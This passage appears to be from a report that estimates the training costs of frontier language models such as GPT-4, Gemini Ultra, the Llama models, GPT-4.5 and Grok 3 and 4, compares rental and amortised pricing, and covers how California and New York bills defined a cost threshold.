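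Even if the estimator uses only contract prices, a run that started in March 2026 would cost 38 per cent more than the same run started five months earlier. The market-value formula, which is based on chips losing value at a steady rate, instead lowers the hardware cost by about an eighth over the same five months. The formula works badly in a shortage. If a chip's price holds steady or rises during the run, its owner loses no value, and the amortised cost shrinks to the electricity. Rent is then a better measure, because it shows what the owner could have earned by renting out the chips.

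### What a lab pays

AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a lab rents a cluster of 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and has a say in its design. A lab that signed such a contract before rents rose keeps paying the old rate. In some deals, a large cloud company rents the cluster from a smaller one and sells the computing to the lab, so the price the large company pays is not the lab's price.

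Labs do not always get a discount. According to Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200 and GB300 chips. That is about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot price for immediate, short-term use. Patel argues that labs cannot rely on the spot market because they need many chips in one place and strong security for their models and their customers' data.

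Some labs buy computing from their own investors. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Such an investor can provide part of its money as cloud credits, which the lab spends on the investor's computers. The value of a credit depends on the investor's list prices. Paying for the invented run with credits at Amazon's advertised rate would use up $1.4 billion of them, although the chips might cost Amazon a third of that or less. The lab would spend very little cash, but it would have given up shares for the credits.

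A company that designs its own chips, as Google does, avoids most of the chip supplier's profit. The saving is easier to see with Nvidia's H100 than with Google's TPUs. Cottier and colleagues put the manufacturing cost of an H100 server at $8,665 per chip. Their allowance for the network raises this to about $10,700, compared with $60,500 at market prices. If Nvidia had trained the invented model on its own chips and counted only the manufacturing cost, the run would have cost about $97 million. This leaves out what Nvidia spent designing the chip and what it could have earned by selling 100,000 of them.

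### What the law would count

Two American states have tried to make training cost a legal criterion. California's SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Under the bill, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would calculate this cost themselves using the "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", as long as their assessment was reasonable. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

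Under this rule, the invented run costs $480 million if the average rent is $2 when training starts. That figure doesn't depend on whether the developer owns its chips, how old they are or what it actually paid. The bill also had a separate test for fine-tuned versions of covered models, which used a $10 million threshold and the market price at the start of fine-tuning. The bill did not specify whether training included failed attempts.

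New York's RAISE Act, which the governor first signed in December 2025, was more precise. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined compute cost as "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run". The developer had to price that compute at the "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" when training began. An earlier draft on the Senate's website lacked the words "final" and "published".

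The first change excludes experiments and abandoned runs, much as Epoch AI does. The second affects the price more, because contract prices are mostly private. At the published rates that IntuitionLabs collected in October 2026, the invented run could cost from $358 million to $1.68 billion, depending on which providers are averaged and how they are weighted. The Act did not require developers to publish the result.

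For a run of this size, the choice would not have changed who had to obey the law, because all those figures are far above $100 million. The dollar test would have mattered for cheaper runs. At the prices in the previous section, a run of just over 10^26 operations could cost as little as $40 million on GB200s with FP8 arithmetic, and neither text would then have covered it.

New York soon dropped the test when the governor signed the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) in March 2026. The act replaced the original text with a version that applies from January 2027 and defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever they cost. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The heavier duties fall on developers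 with yearly revenue above $500 million. The invented run would count as 3.5 × 10^26 operations, and its developer would not have to work out a price.

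## What did GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and the Llama models cost?

None of the training runs for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra or the Llama models comes close to a billion dollars by any of the usual methods of estimating cost. OpenAI, Google and Meta announced these models between March 2023 and April 2025, and Poleg finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. They are still the best cases to study because outsiders know more about how they were made than about how most later frontier models were made.

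### GPT-4

The only figure from OpenAI came from its chief executive, Sam Altman. At an event at MIT, someone asked him about speculation that training GPT-4 had cost $100 million. According to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he replied that it had cost more than that and did not elaborate. Fortune (2024) called this vague, with reason. Altman gave no upper limit, and it is unclear whether he meant the final run or the whole project.

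Outside estimates of the final run are lower. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) works with Epoch AI to estimate training costs for the AI Index, its yearly survey of the field. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* gives $78,352,034 for GPT-4, and the *AI Index Report 2025* gives $79 million. Cottier and colleagues' amortised estimate is $40 million.

Cottier and his colleague Robi Rahman led the work on both estimates. The two estimates differ mainly because the AI Index uses cloud companies' published prices for a chip-hour, while the amortised figure leaves out those companies' profit.

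Altman may have been talking about the whole project. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for all of GPT-4's development cost $90 million. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of development cost in the four models they examined, so the total for GPT-4 would be about $140 million to $190 million, which fits well with "more than $100 million".

The final run alone may have cost more than $100 million, which would also be consistent with Altman's remark. The true cost at rental prices would only have to be 28 per cent above the AI Index figure, and the 90 per cent range around the amortised estimate runs from $12 million to $160 million.

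### Gemini Ultra

Google announced Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, in late 2023. Stanford HAI estimates that it cost $192 million to train, the highest training cost listed in the 2025 edition of its AI Index.

The calculation again multiplies chip-hours by a cloud price, this time for Google's own TPU v4 chips. The AI Index does not list the hours or the price for Gemini Ultra, but other estimates allow a rough reconstruction. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, based partly on hardware details and partly on test scores. A TPU v4 has about 28 per cent of an H100's peak speed, so at 40 per cent utilisation the run would have taken about 125 million TPU-hours. That is equivalent to 52,000 chips running for 100 days, the training time Stanford HAI gives. Each TPU-hour would have to cost about $1.54 for the total to reach $192 million.

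Cottier and colleagues' amortised estimate for Gemini Ultra is only $30 million. The rental-price estimate is more than six times as high, whereas for GPT-4 it is twice the amortised one. Gemini Ultra therefore looks more than twice as expensive as GPT-4 by rental price, but a quarter cheaper by amortised cost.

The cost per operation shows where the difference comes from. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

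| Cost per 10^18 FLOP | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Published cloud prices | $3.70 | $3.80 |
| Amortised | $1.90 | $0.60 |

At published cloud prices, OpenAI and Google would have paid nearly the same for each operation. The amortised estimates put Google's cost per operation at about a third of OpenAI's, mostly because the study assigns a low value to Google's chips.

The reconstruction also gives an idea of how uncertain the $30 million figure is. A TPU v4, including its share of the server and network, cost about $10,400 and was worth roughly $5,000 when training began. Over 125 million chip-hours, the chips would have lost about $23 million in value. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cluster needed about 35 megawatts at full load and that TPUs draw 43 per cent of their rated power on average. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds less than $4 million, for a total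 of about $27 million.

Nearly all of that total depends on a chip price chosen as a compromise between two guesses, $2,200 and $12,100. The low guess would reduce the total to about $13 million, and the high one would raise it to about $57 million. The study's 90 per cent range for models trained on TPUs, which also allows for the other uncertainties, implies a total of $6 million to $150 million.

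The AI Index figure is higher than that range because it is roughly what an outside customer would have paid Google for the same computing.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama models are the easiest to price because Meta publishes the chip-hours used to train them. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with text from Meta's documentation, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and came out in the summer of 2024. The two smaller models bring the family's total to 39.3 million.

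The number of chip-hours is plausible. Multiplying 6 by 405 billion parameters and roughly 15 trillion tokens gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists 3.8 × 10^25. If Epoch AI's figure is right, each chip averaged 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 35 per cent of its peak, which is normal for a large run. An outsider who assumed 40 per cent of peak would have estimated 27 million chip-hours, 13 per cent too few.

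The cost then depends only on the price of an H100-hour.

| Price per H100-hour | Basis | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| $0.95 | Amortised, at SemiAnalysis' purchase cost of $31,250 per chip | $29 million |
| $1.73 | Amortised, at a purchase cost of $60,500 per chip | $53 million |
| $2.00 | Market rent | $62 million |
| $3.00 | Expensive rental deals around 2023 | $93 million |
| $5.51 | Rate implied by the AI Index figure | $170 million |
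| $32.43 | Rate needed to reach a billion dollars | $1,000 million |

The amortised rates are taken from the invented run on year-old chips. That age is about right for the chips behind a model that Meta trained in the first half of 2024.

Stanford HAI estimates that the run cost $170 million, nearly three times the cost at $2 per chip-hour. A different count of chip-hours could explain only a small part of the gap. Stanford HAI says the run lasted about 90 days, and the forum post *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* implies that Meta used about 16,000 H100s. That comes to 35 million chip-hours, which would have to cost $4.92 each to reach $170 million. Even if the estimate mistakenly included the whole Llama 3.1 family, the rate would be $4.33.

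So most of the gap must come from the price. When the developer's usual cloud company has no price for a chip, Stanford HAI uses another company's. Meta trained on its own chips, so the estimate probably uses a large cloud company's published rate. The implied $5.51 is close to the $5.97 that Amazon charged for prepaid capacity in October 2026, and far above the contract rental rates that SemiAnalysis reports.

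The reported cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of the same period, also supports the lower figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that it cost "a few $10M's to train", which fits $62 million better than $170 million. Epoch AI estimates the model's compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI based its estimate on test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

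A reasonable range for the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B is $50 million to $95 million at 2023 and 2024 prices. The AI Index figure is better read as the price a customer with no bargaining power would pay.

### Llama 4 and the unreleased Behemoth

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, that were cheap to train. Both are mixture-of-experts models with 17 billion active parameters. The *Meta Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes Meta's figures of 5.0 million H100-hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. At $2 an hour, that is $10 million for Scout and $4.8 million for Maverick. Together, the two models took less than a quarter of the chip time of Llama 3.1 405B.

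These figures cover only pretraining. Meta also used reinforcement learning but did not say how much computing it took. Stanford CRFM marked Meta down for leaving out the total FLOP, the number of chips and the length of the runs in days. Scout's 40 trillion training tokens imply about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and Maverick's 22 trillion imply about 2.2 × 10^24.

The most expensive Llama 4 model was Behemoth, which served as a teacher for Maverick. Meta previewed it in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), but held it back because it was still training and never released it. The preview gives enough detail to estimate its cost. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters and nearly 2 trillion in total, and its training data contained more than 30 trillion tokens. Meta trained it in the 8-bit FP8 format on 32,000 GPUs, each averaging 390 trillion operations a second.

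Training compute: 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Chip-hours: 5.2 × 10^25 / (3,600 × 3.9 × 10^14) ≈ 37 million

This is 48 days of work for the whole cluster, which would cost about $74 million at $2 an hour, or $204 million at the $5.51 implied by the AI Index figure for Llama 3.1. Epoch AI gives the same compute total, which it calls preliminary, and *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* also gives about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the post, Meta should have had more than 100,000 H100s by then, so the run used only a fraction of the company's chips.

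Meta may have trained Behemoth on more data after the preview, and the cost of its RL is unknown. But a billion dollars at $2 an hour would pay for all 32,000 chips for 21 months, and no credible estimate puts the run near that. Buying the cluster of 32,000 H100s, however, with their servers and networking, would have cost $1 billion to $1.9 billion at the two purchase costs in the table above.

Maverick's own pretraining cost about $5 million, but adding the full cost of pretraining Behemoth, its teacher model, would bring the total to $79 million.

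### How far each run was from a billion dollars

The first column of figures below uses the AI Index estimates for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Llama 3.1, and a price of $5.51 per H100-hour for Llama 4. The amortised figures for the Llama models use $1.73 per H100-hour. The last column divides a billion dollars by the highest figure in the row.

| Model | Published cloud prices | $2 per H100-hour | Amortised | Distance from $1 billion |
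|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $79 million | – | $40 million | 13 times |
| Gemini Ultra | $192 million | – | $30 million | 5 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $170 million | $62 million | $53 million | 6 times |
| Llama 4 Scout, pretraining | $28 million | $10 million | $9 million | 36 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick, pretraining | $13 million | $5 million | $4 million | 76 times |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, pretraining on 30 trillion tokens | $204 million | $74 million | $64 million | 5 times |

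The number of chip-hours used to train Gemini Ultra is also uncertain, perhaps by a factor of 3. Three times as many chip-hours would cost $576 million at published prices.

### Adding experiments and staff

Cottier and colleagues use a development multiplier of between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. Their evidence is thin but fairly consistent. Meta's engineers put the total for OPT-175B at roughly twice its largest run, and BLOOM's developers used about 63 per cent of their compute on smaller models.

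Staff costs are harder to estimate. Cottier and colleagues start from the list of contributors to each model, 284 for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra, and guess how much of their time each person spent on it. For GPT-4 the median guess is 20 per cent. Median pay, including shares in the company, is $330,000 a year. On these figures, staff account for 49 per cent of Gemini Ultra's development cost, the highest share of the four models. Cottier and colleagues suspect that this is too high, because many of the people on Google's long list may have contributed very little. Google's cheap chips also make the staff share look larger. Energy accounts for only 2 to 6 per cent of the cost across the four models.

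The table applies these shares to the two models. The last row is a deliberately high estimate, based on published cloud prices and four times the compute used in the final run.

| | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Final run, amortised | $40 million | $30 million |
| Computing for the whole project, amortised | about $90 million | about $66 million |
| Staff | $45 million to $95 million | about $63 million |
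| **Development cost** | **$140 million to $190 million** | **about $130 million** |
| High case | about $410 million | about $830 million |

Neither model therefore reaches a billion dollars even with experiments and staff included, although the high estimate for Gemini Ultra comes fairly close. A larger multiplier could take it past a billion. If the final run made up only 10 per cent of Google's research and development computing, as Denain and Wu found for final runs at OpenAI, the total would be $1.9 billion at published prices. But most of that would be the cost of Google's research programme, of which Gemini Ultra was only one result.

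## Did GPT-4.5, Grok 3 or Grok 4 reach a billion dollars?

Probably none of the three cost a billion dollars to train, but all came much closer than the models before them. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3 the same month and Grok 4 in July. At about $2 per H100-hour, the central estimates for the three range from $370 million to $490 million. Grok 4 is the most likely of them to have reached a billion, because outsiders know very little about how much reinforcement learning (RL) xAI used to train it.

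### GPT-4.5

OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the scale of GPT-4.5. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) called it the company's largest model so far and said it was trained on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers. Axios reported that OpenAI declined to give the model's size or the computing resources behind it. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reports outside guesses of 4 or 5 trillion parameters, against as many as 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. These guesses are little help in estimating training compute with the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the parameters are active for each token or how much data the model processed.

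In a talk about the pretraining of GPT-4.5, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the compute they needed "was not available as part of one cluster" (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT-4.5*). The team was aiming for "another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters at once. According to another remark in the talk, each whole number in OpenAI's GPT series conventionally stands for a hundredfold increase, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is about tenfold.

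Epoch AI estimates the cost from the number of chips and the length of the run, because it has better evidence for those than for the number of operations. Its chip count comes mainly from a Microsoft cluster in Goodyear, Arizona, which it studied in satellite images. It thinks the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. The low and high values in the table are Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentiles, and the middle values are the geometric means of the two.

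| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Rent per H100-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| **Cost of the run** | **$130 million** | **$392 million** | **$1,188 million** |

The run cost more than a billion dollars if all three inputs are at their high values, which is much less likely than any one of them being high. If the inputs vary independently and follow log-normal distributions, there is an 80 per cent chance that the run cost between about $205 million and $750 million, and about a 3 per cent chance that it cost more than a billion.

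The chip count is the least certain input. Epoch AI's evidence is mostly about one site, but Tootoonchian said one cluster was not enough. If OpenAI used a second site of similar size for the whole run, the middle estimate would double to nearly $800 million.

Other ways of estimating the run's cost give lower or similar figures. The table below uses $2 per H100-hour and, for estimates that start from an operation count, 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation.

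| Starting point | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure from test scores | 44 million | $89 million |
| Ten times GPT-4's compute, or 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 146 million | $292 million |
| Middle values for chips and days | 185 million | $370 million |

The first figure is probably much too low, because estimates from test scores come out too low for inefficient models, and GPT-4.5 disappointed people given its size. The second assumes that the "10x jump" was in raw operations and that training ran at normal efficiency, which it may not have. In the talk, one of the engineers recalled that the estimated time to completion was at one point two years, before the team fixed several problems and greatly improved performance. The estimate from chips and days is the most reliable here, because chips cost the same per hour however efficiently they run.

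Epoch AI's other publications give similar figures. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says in a note that GPT-4.5's cost was "slightly lower" than Grok 4's, which was around $500 million. The main text uses $200 million for pretraining, but only as a round number in a worked example. Denain and Wu estimate that all of OpenAI's final training runs for 2024, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. These figures all come from Epoch AI and partly from the same calculation, so they don't confirm one another.

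At $2 per H100-hour, OpenAI would have needed 500 million H100-hours for the final run to cost a billion dollars, which is 2.7 times the middle estimate. At $3 an hour, 100,000 H100s would have reached a billion dollars in 139 days.

### The earlier attempts at Orion

OpenAI's internal name for GPT-4.5 was Orion. Two former employees told Kahn that the company had originally meant it to be GPT-5, but it never showed the across-the-board improvement expected of a model with that name.

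The best-known cost figure for Orion comes from the Wall Street Journal's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), which reported that a six-month training run can cost around half a billion dollars, based on public and private estimates. It also reported that OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and that each time new problems appeared and the results fell short of the researchers' hopes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* summarises the article.

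At $2 an hour, half a billion dollars would pay for 57,000 H100s for six months, which is close to the middle of Epoch AI's range. But the Journal's figure is a general price for a run of that length, not the actual cost of either of the two runs. An AI-generated abstract of the article circulating online wrongly describes "multiple training runs, each costing approximately half a billion dollars".

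Two six-month runs at that price would together cost a billion dollars, but the first was probably smaller. According to TechSpot's account of the same article, it went more slowly than expected, which suggested that a larger, full-scale run would take an extremely long time. That sounds more like a big trial than a full attempt at the final model. OpenAI's engineers also mentioned "a number of very large de-risking runs" in their talk, and the Journal's sources may have been counting one of these. Nobody has published how many chips any of the earlier runs used or how long they took.

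Abandoned attempts and trials are development costs, so they don't change the cost of the final run, but they make it quite plausible that GPT-4.5 cost a billion dollars to develop. Cottier and colleagues' multiplier of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, would put all the computing for the project at $470 million to $1.6 billion, with a middle value of about $860 million, not including staff pay.

### GPT-5 used less

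OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each taken more than the model before it.

According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most language models received roughly a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then found reinforcement learning methods that made "reasoning models" possible, and tripling the small post-training budget became at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining one. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training is no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new kind.

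The new methods let OpenAI save money. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't also apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it had too little time. RL on a larger model needs more experiments and more computing for each one, as well as training tasks that take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since 2023.

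GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP if it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. A run of that size costs about $1.4 billion on H100s with 16-bit arithmetic, so OpenAI would have passed the billion-dollar mark in 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would have occupied at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 GPUs OpenAI had at the start of the year. He thought tying up so many for months "would be pretty irresponsible", because the company needed them for its customers and its experiments.

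The growth in compute continued at xAI but slowed at most other companies. Epoch AI finds that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Over the same period, the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The most expensive model was often no longer the best one, so a forecaster who extended the trend for the largest runs could easily overestimate how much compute the companies with the best models would use.

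A training run with fewer operations isn't necessarily cheaper, because RL uses chips inefficiently. At 5 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP of RL would take 556 million H100-hours and cost $1.1 billion. GPT-5 would have needed RL on about that scale to cost a billion dollars, and it didn't get that much if Epoch AI is right that OpenAI could not yet scale RL very far. Epoch AI does think that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

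### Grok 3

xAI was more open about its hardware than OpenAI, mostly because it was proud of it. Its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, started up in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s. Musk announced that pretraining for Grok 3 was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2", in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. At the launch, xAI's researchers made it 10 to 15 times, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025).

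Smartprix's *xAI Announces Grok 3 AI Model Trained With 200 Million GPU-Hours* gives the most useful figure, the total chip time. Those 200 million hours equal 83 days on 100,000 chips and cost $400 million at $2 an hour.

Musk's comparison with Grok 2 supports this. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2's training took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so ten times as much is 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, that takes 208 million H100-hours.

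Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 3's training compute is higher, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. To do that much computation in 200 million chip-hours, each chip would have to average 64 per cent of its 16-bit peak, well above the usual 30 to 50 per cent. Either xAI did some of the arithmetic in the faster FP8 format, or the estimate of FLOP or chip-hours is wrong. If the FLOP estimate is right and xAI used only 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, the run took 319 million chip-hours and cost about $640 million.

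Some estimates for Grok 3 are much higher. In an article on Stanford's AI Index, Tom's Hardware wrote that the model "could potentially have cost $1 billion or more". The article gives no calculation, but it puts Grok 2 at $107 million and notes that Grok 3 reportedly used ten times as many GPUs, which would make $1.07 billion. The Grok 2 figure is high. Training Grok 2 would have taken about 21 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, so $107 million implies more than $5 per H100-hour. At $2, Grok 2 would have cost about $42 million and a model ten times its size about $420 million.

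Multibillion-dollar figures for Grok 3 make sense only as the price of the cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus contained more than $7 billion of hardware by June 2025, when it was much larger than the machine that pretrained Grok 3. SemiAnalysis counts roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and about 30,000 of the newer GB200s. Dividing $7 billion by the total number of chips gives about $30,000 per chip, including its share of the other equipment. At that average, the original 100,000 H100s cost around $3 billion, or $6 billion at the higher purchase cost used in the earlier examples.

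xAI went on using those chips after Grok 3. At the amortised rates of $0.95 to $1.73 per chip-hour from the Llama estimates, the 200 million hours cost between $190 million and $346 million, and probably a bit less because the chips were older by then. Charging the entire cluster to Grok 3 would also mean that Grok 4, which xAI trained on the same machines, cost hardly anything apart from electricity.

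At $2 per H100-hour, the Grok 3 training run would have needed 500 million H100-hours to cost a billion dollars. Grok 3 launched in mid-February 2025, at most about 170 days after Colossus opened. If all of the first 100,000 chips had worked on the model the whole time, the cost would have been about $816 million.

Grok 3 could have exceeded that limit, because xAI was expanding the cluster and had not finished training the model at launch. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) said that the model was still in training and would get frequent updates over the next few months. If the 200 million hours cover only the training before the launch, the later updates would have had to use another 300 million to reach a billion dollars. That would have taken all 200,000 chips two more months, while xAI also needed them to train Grok 4.

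### How Epoch AI priced Grok 4

Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 is the most detailed available for any of these models. It starts from 246 million H100-hours, a figure Epoch AI derived from what it knew about the resources behind Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up training since.

It then priced the hours in two ways. For the rental-price cost, it used a rent of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour (90 per cent confidence interval), which gives a total of $467 million to $541 million. The rent range is much narrower than the $1.50 to $3.00 that Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, so rent adds very little to the uncertainty.

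For the amortised cost, it used the rate at which new chips improve to work out how long the old ones keep their value, and charged the run for its share of that time. Then it added electricity, which it calculated as follows:

246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 million kWh

The type of H100 in Colossus draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. The factor of 2.03 covers other computing equipment, such as network switches, 1.2 covers cooling and power supply losses, and 0.75 is the average load. The result is 310 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI assumed a price of $0.08 to $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, at which the electricity would cost between $25 million and $62 million. That leaves about $450 million for the hardware, or $1.83 per chip-hour.

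Both methods gave $490 million. Their agreement supports the estimated price of a chip-hour but not the number of chip-hours, because both methods use the same figure of 246 million. That figure rests on vague statements from xAI, and if it is wrong by a factor of two, both cost estimates are wrong by the same factor.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about half of Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 150,000. If the difference came entirely from less chip time, Grok 4 would have taken about 118 million H100-hours and cost about $240 million. But Stanford HAI may have assumed cleaner electricity or more efficient equipment, so its lower estimate is weak evidence about the cost.

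Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours. That would have cost a billion dollars only if an H100 rented for $4.07 an hour. At $2 an hour, the run would have needed about twice as many hours to reach a billion dollars, and would have used about 630 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

### How much RL did Grok 4 receive?

The number of hours depends mostly on the RL. xAI explained in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had scaled up pretraining with Grok 3, and that for Grok 4 it used its 200,000-GPU cluster to run RL "at pretraining scale". It described no new pretraining, so Grok 4 seems to be the Grok 3 base model, or one very like it, with a very large RL stage added.

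At the launch of Grok 4, Musk said that it had received "100 times more training than Grok 2", R&D World reported. Taken literally, that would be 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would keep all 200,000 chips busy for 434 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Even in FP8, at twice the speed, it would take 217 days, and only about 140 passed between the launches of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Musk got the figure of 100 by multiplying two tenfold increases, and the second seems to have been in RL alone. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, but calls them dubious and says other estimates are closer to 10^26.

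The claim that RL ran "at pretraining scale" is harder to dismiss. It could mean that RL used as many chip-hours as pretraining, as many operations, or only as many chips at a time. These readings lead to very different costs. The table adds different amounts of RL to 200 million H100-hours of pretraining, with every hour priced at $2.

| Size of the RL stage | H100-hours of RL | RL alone | With pretraining |
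|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder of Epoch AI's 246 million hours | 46 million | $92 million | $492 million |
| As many chip-hours as pretraining | 200 million | $400 million | $800 million |
| Enough to reach a billion dollars | 300 million | $600 million | $1,000 million |
| As many operations as pretraining, at a third of the utilisation | 600 million | $1,200 million | $1,600 million |

The last row assumes that RL uses the chips much less efficiently than pretraining. That assumption is fairly safe, but nobody knows how large the difference is. Denain and Wu use 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for RL in the body of their article and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix.

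xAI had enough chips for any of these. Over the 140 days between the two launches, 200,000 chips provide about 670 million chip-hours. To bring the total to a billion dollars, xAI would have had to spend 45 per cent of them on Grok 4's RL. The last row would take 90 per cent, which is hard to believe of a company that was also updating Grok 3, running experiments and serving customers.

The strongest reason to favour the smaller figures is xAI's other claim, that Grok 4 received ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3. If Grok 4's RL took 300 million hours, Grok 3's must have taken 30 million, or 15 per cent as much chip time as its pretraining. In most earlier models, post-training had used about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Grok 3 was a reasoning model and certainly received more RL than that, but 15 per cent would have been a lot for early 2025. If the figure was 2 or 3 per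 cent, Grok 4's RL would have taken 40 million to 60 million hours, close to the 46 million implied by Epoch AI's total.

So $490 million is a reasonable central estimate for Grok 4, and $800 million is possible. To cost $1 billion, the run would have needed 50% more chip-hours for RL than for pretraining. The public evidence doesn't rule this out, but nothing xAI has said implies it.

### Counting the pretraining once or twice

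If Epoch AI's total is right, Grok 4's full training cost $492 million, of which RL accounted for about $92 million. The smaller figure is what xAI had to spend to get from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Another company could have made Grok 4 for that amount only if it already had a base model as good as Grok 3's.

The larger figure is the more defensible cost for the run behind a released model, because Grok 4 would have none of its abilities without the pretraining. Using it also treats developers equally. If xAI had pretrained a new base model of the same size for Grok 4, the total would also have been $492 million, and reusing an old one should not make the training look five times cheaper.

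Adding up the costs of several models is harder because the $400 million of pretraining can be assigned in different ways. The table shows three, leaving out Grok 3's own RL, whose cost is unknown.

| Where the pretraining goes | Grok 3 | Grok 4 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full to each model | $400 million | $492 million | $892 million |
| To Grok 3 only | $400 million | $92 million | $492 million |
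| Half to each | $200 million | $292 million | $492 million |

xAI spent $492 million on the two models in this example, so the sum in the first row is $400 million too high. With the larger RL stage of 200 million hours, the double count would even create a false billion. Grok 3 at $400 million and Grok 4 at $800 million appear to add up to $1.2 billion, although xAI would have spent only $800 million.

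### The same runs at published cloud prices

All these estimates use rental prices of around $2 to $3 per GPU-hour. The AI Index figures for earlier models imply much higher prices, such as $5.51 per H100-hour for Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, training each of the three models would have cost more than a billion dollars.

| Model | H100-hours | At $2.00 | At $5.51 | Rent needed for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
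| GPT-4.5 | 185 million | $370 million | $1,019 million | $5.41 |
| Grok 3 | 200 million | $400 million | $1,102 million | $5.00 |
| Grok 4 | 246 million | $492 million | $1,355 million | $4.07 |

Comparing the AI Index's figure of $192 million for Gemini Ultra with Epoch AI's figure of $490 million for Grok 4 therefore understates how much costs grew. On the AI Index's pricing, costs rose about sevenfold, and the first billion-dollar run may have taken place in 2024.

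But neither company paid close to the published hourly price of $5.51. xAI owned its chips, and OpenAI rented tens of thousands at a time from Microsoft, its largest investor. No customer could have rented 100,000 H100s in one place at published hourly rates, so the published price hardly applies to runs of this size.

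## Has any model of 2026 passed a billion dollars?

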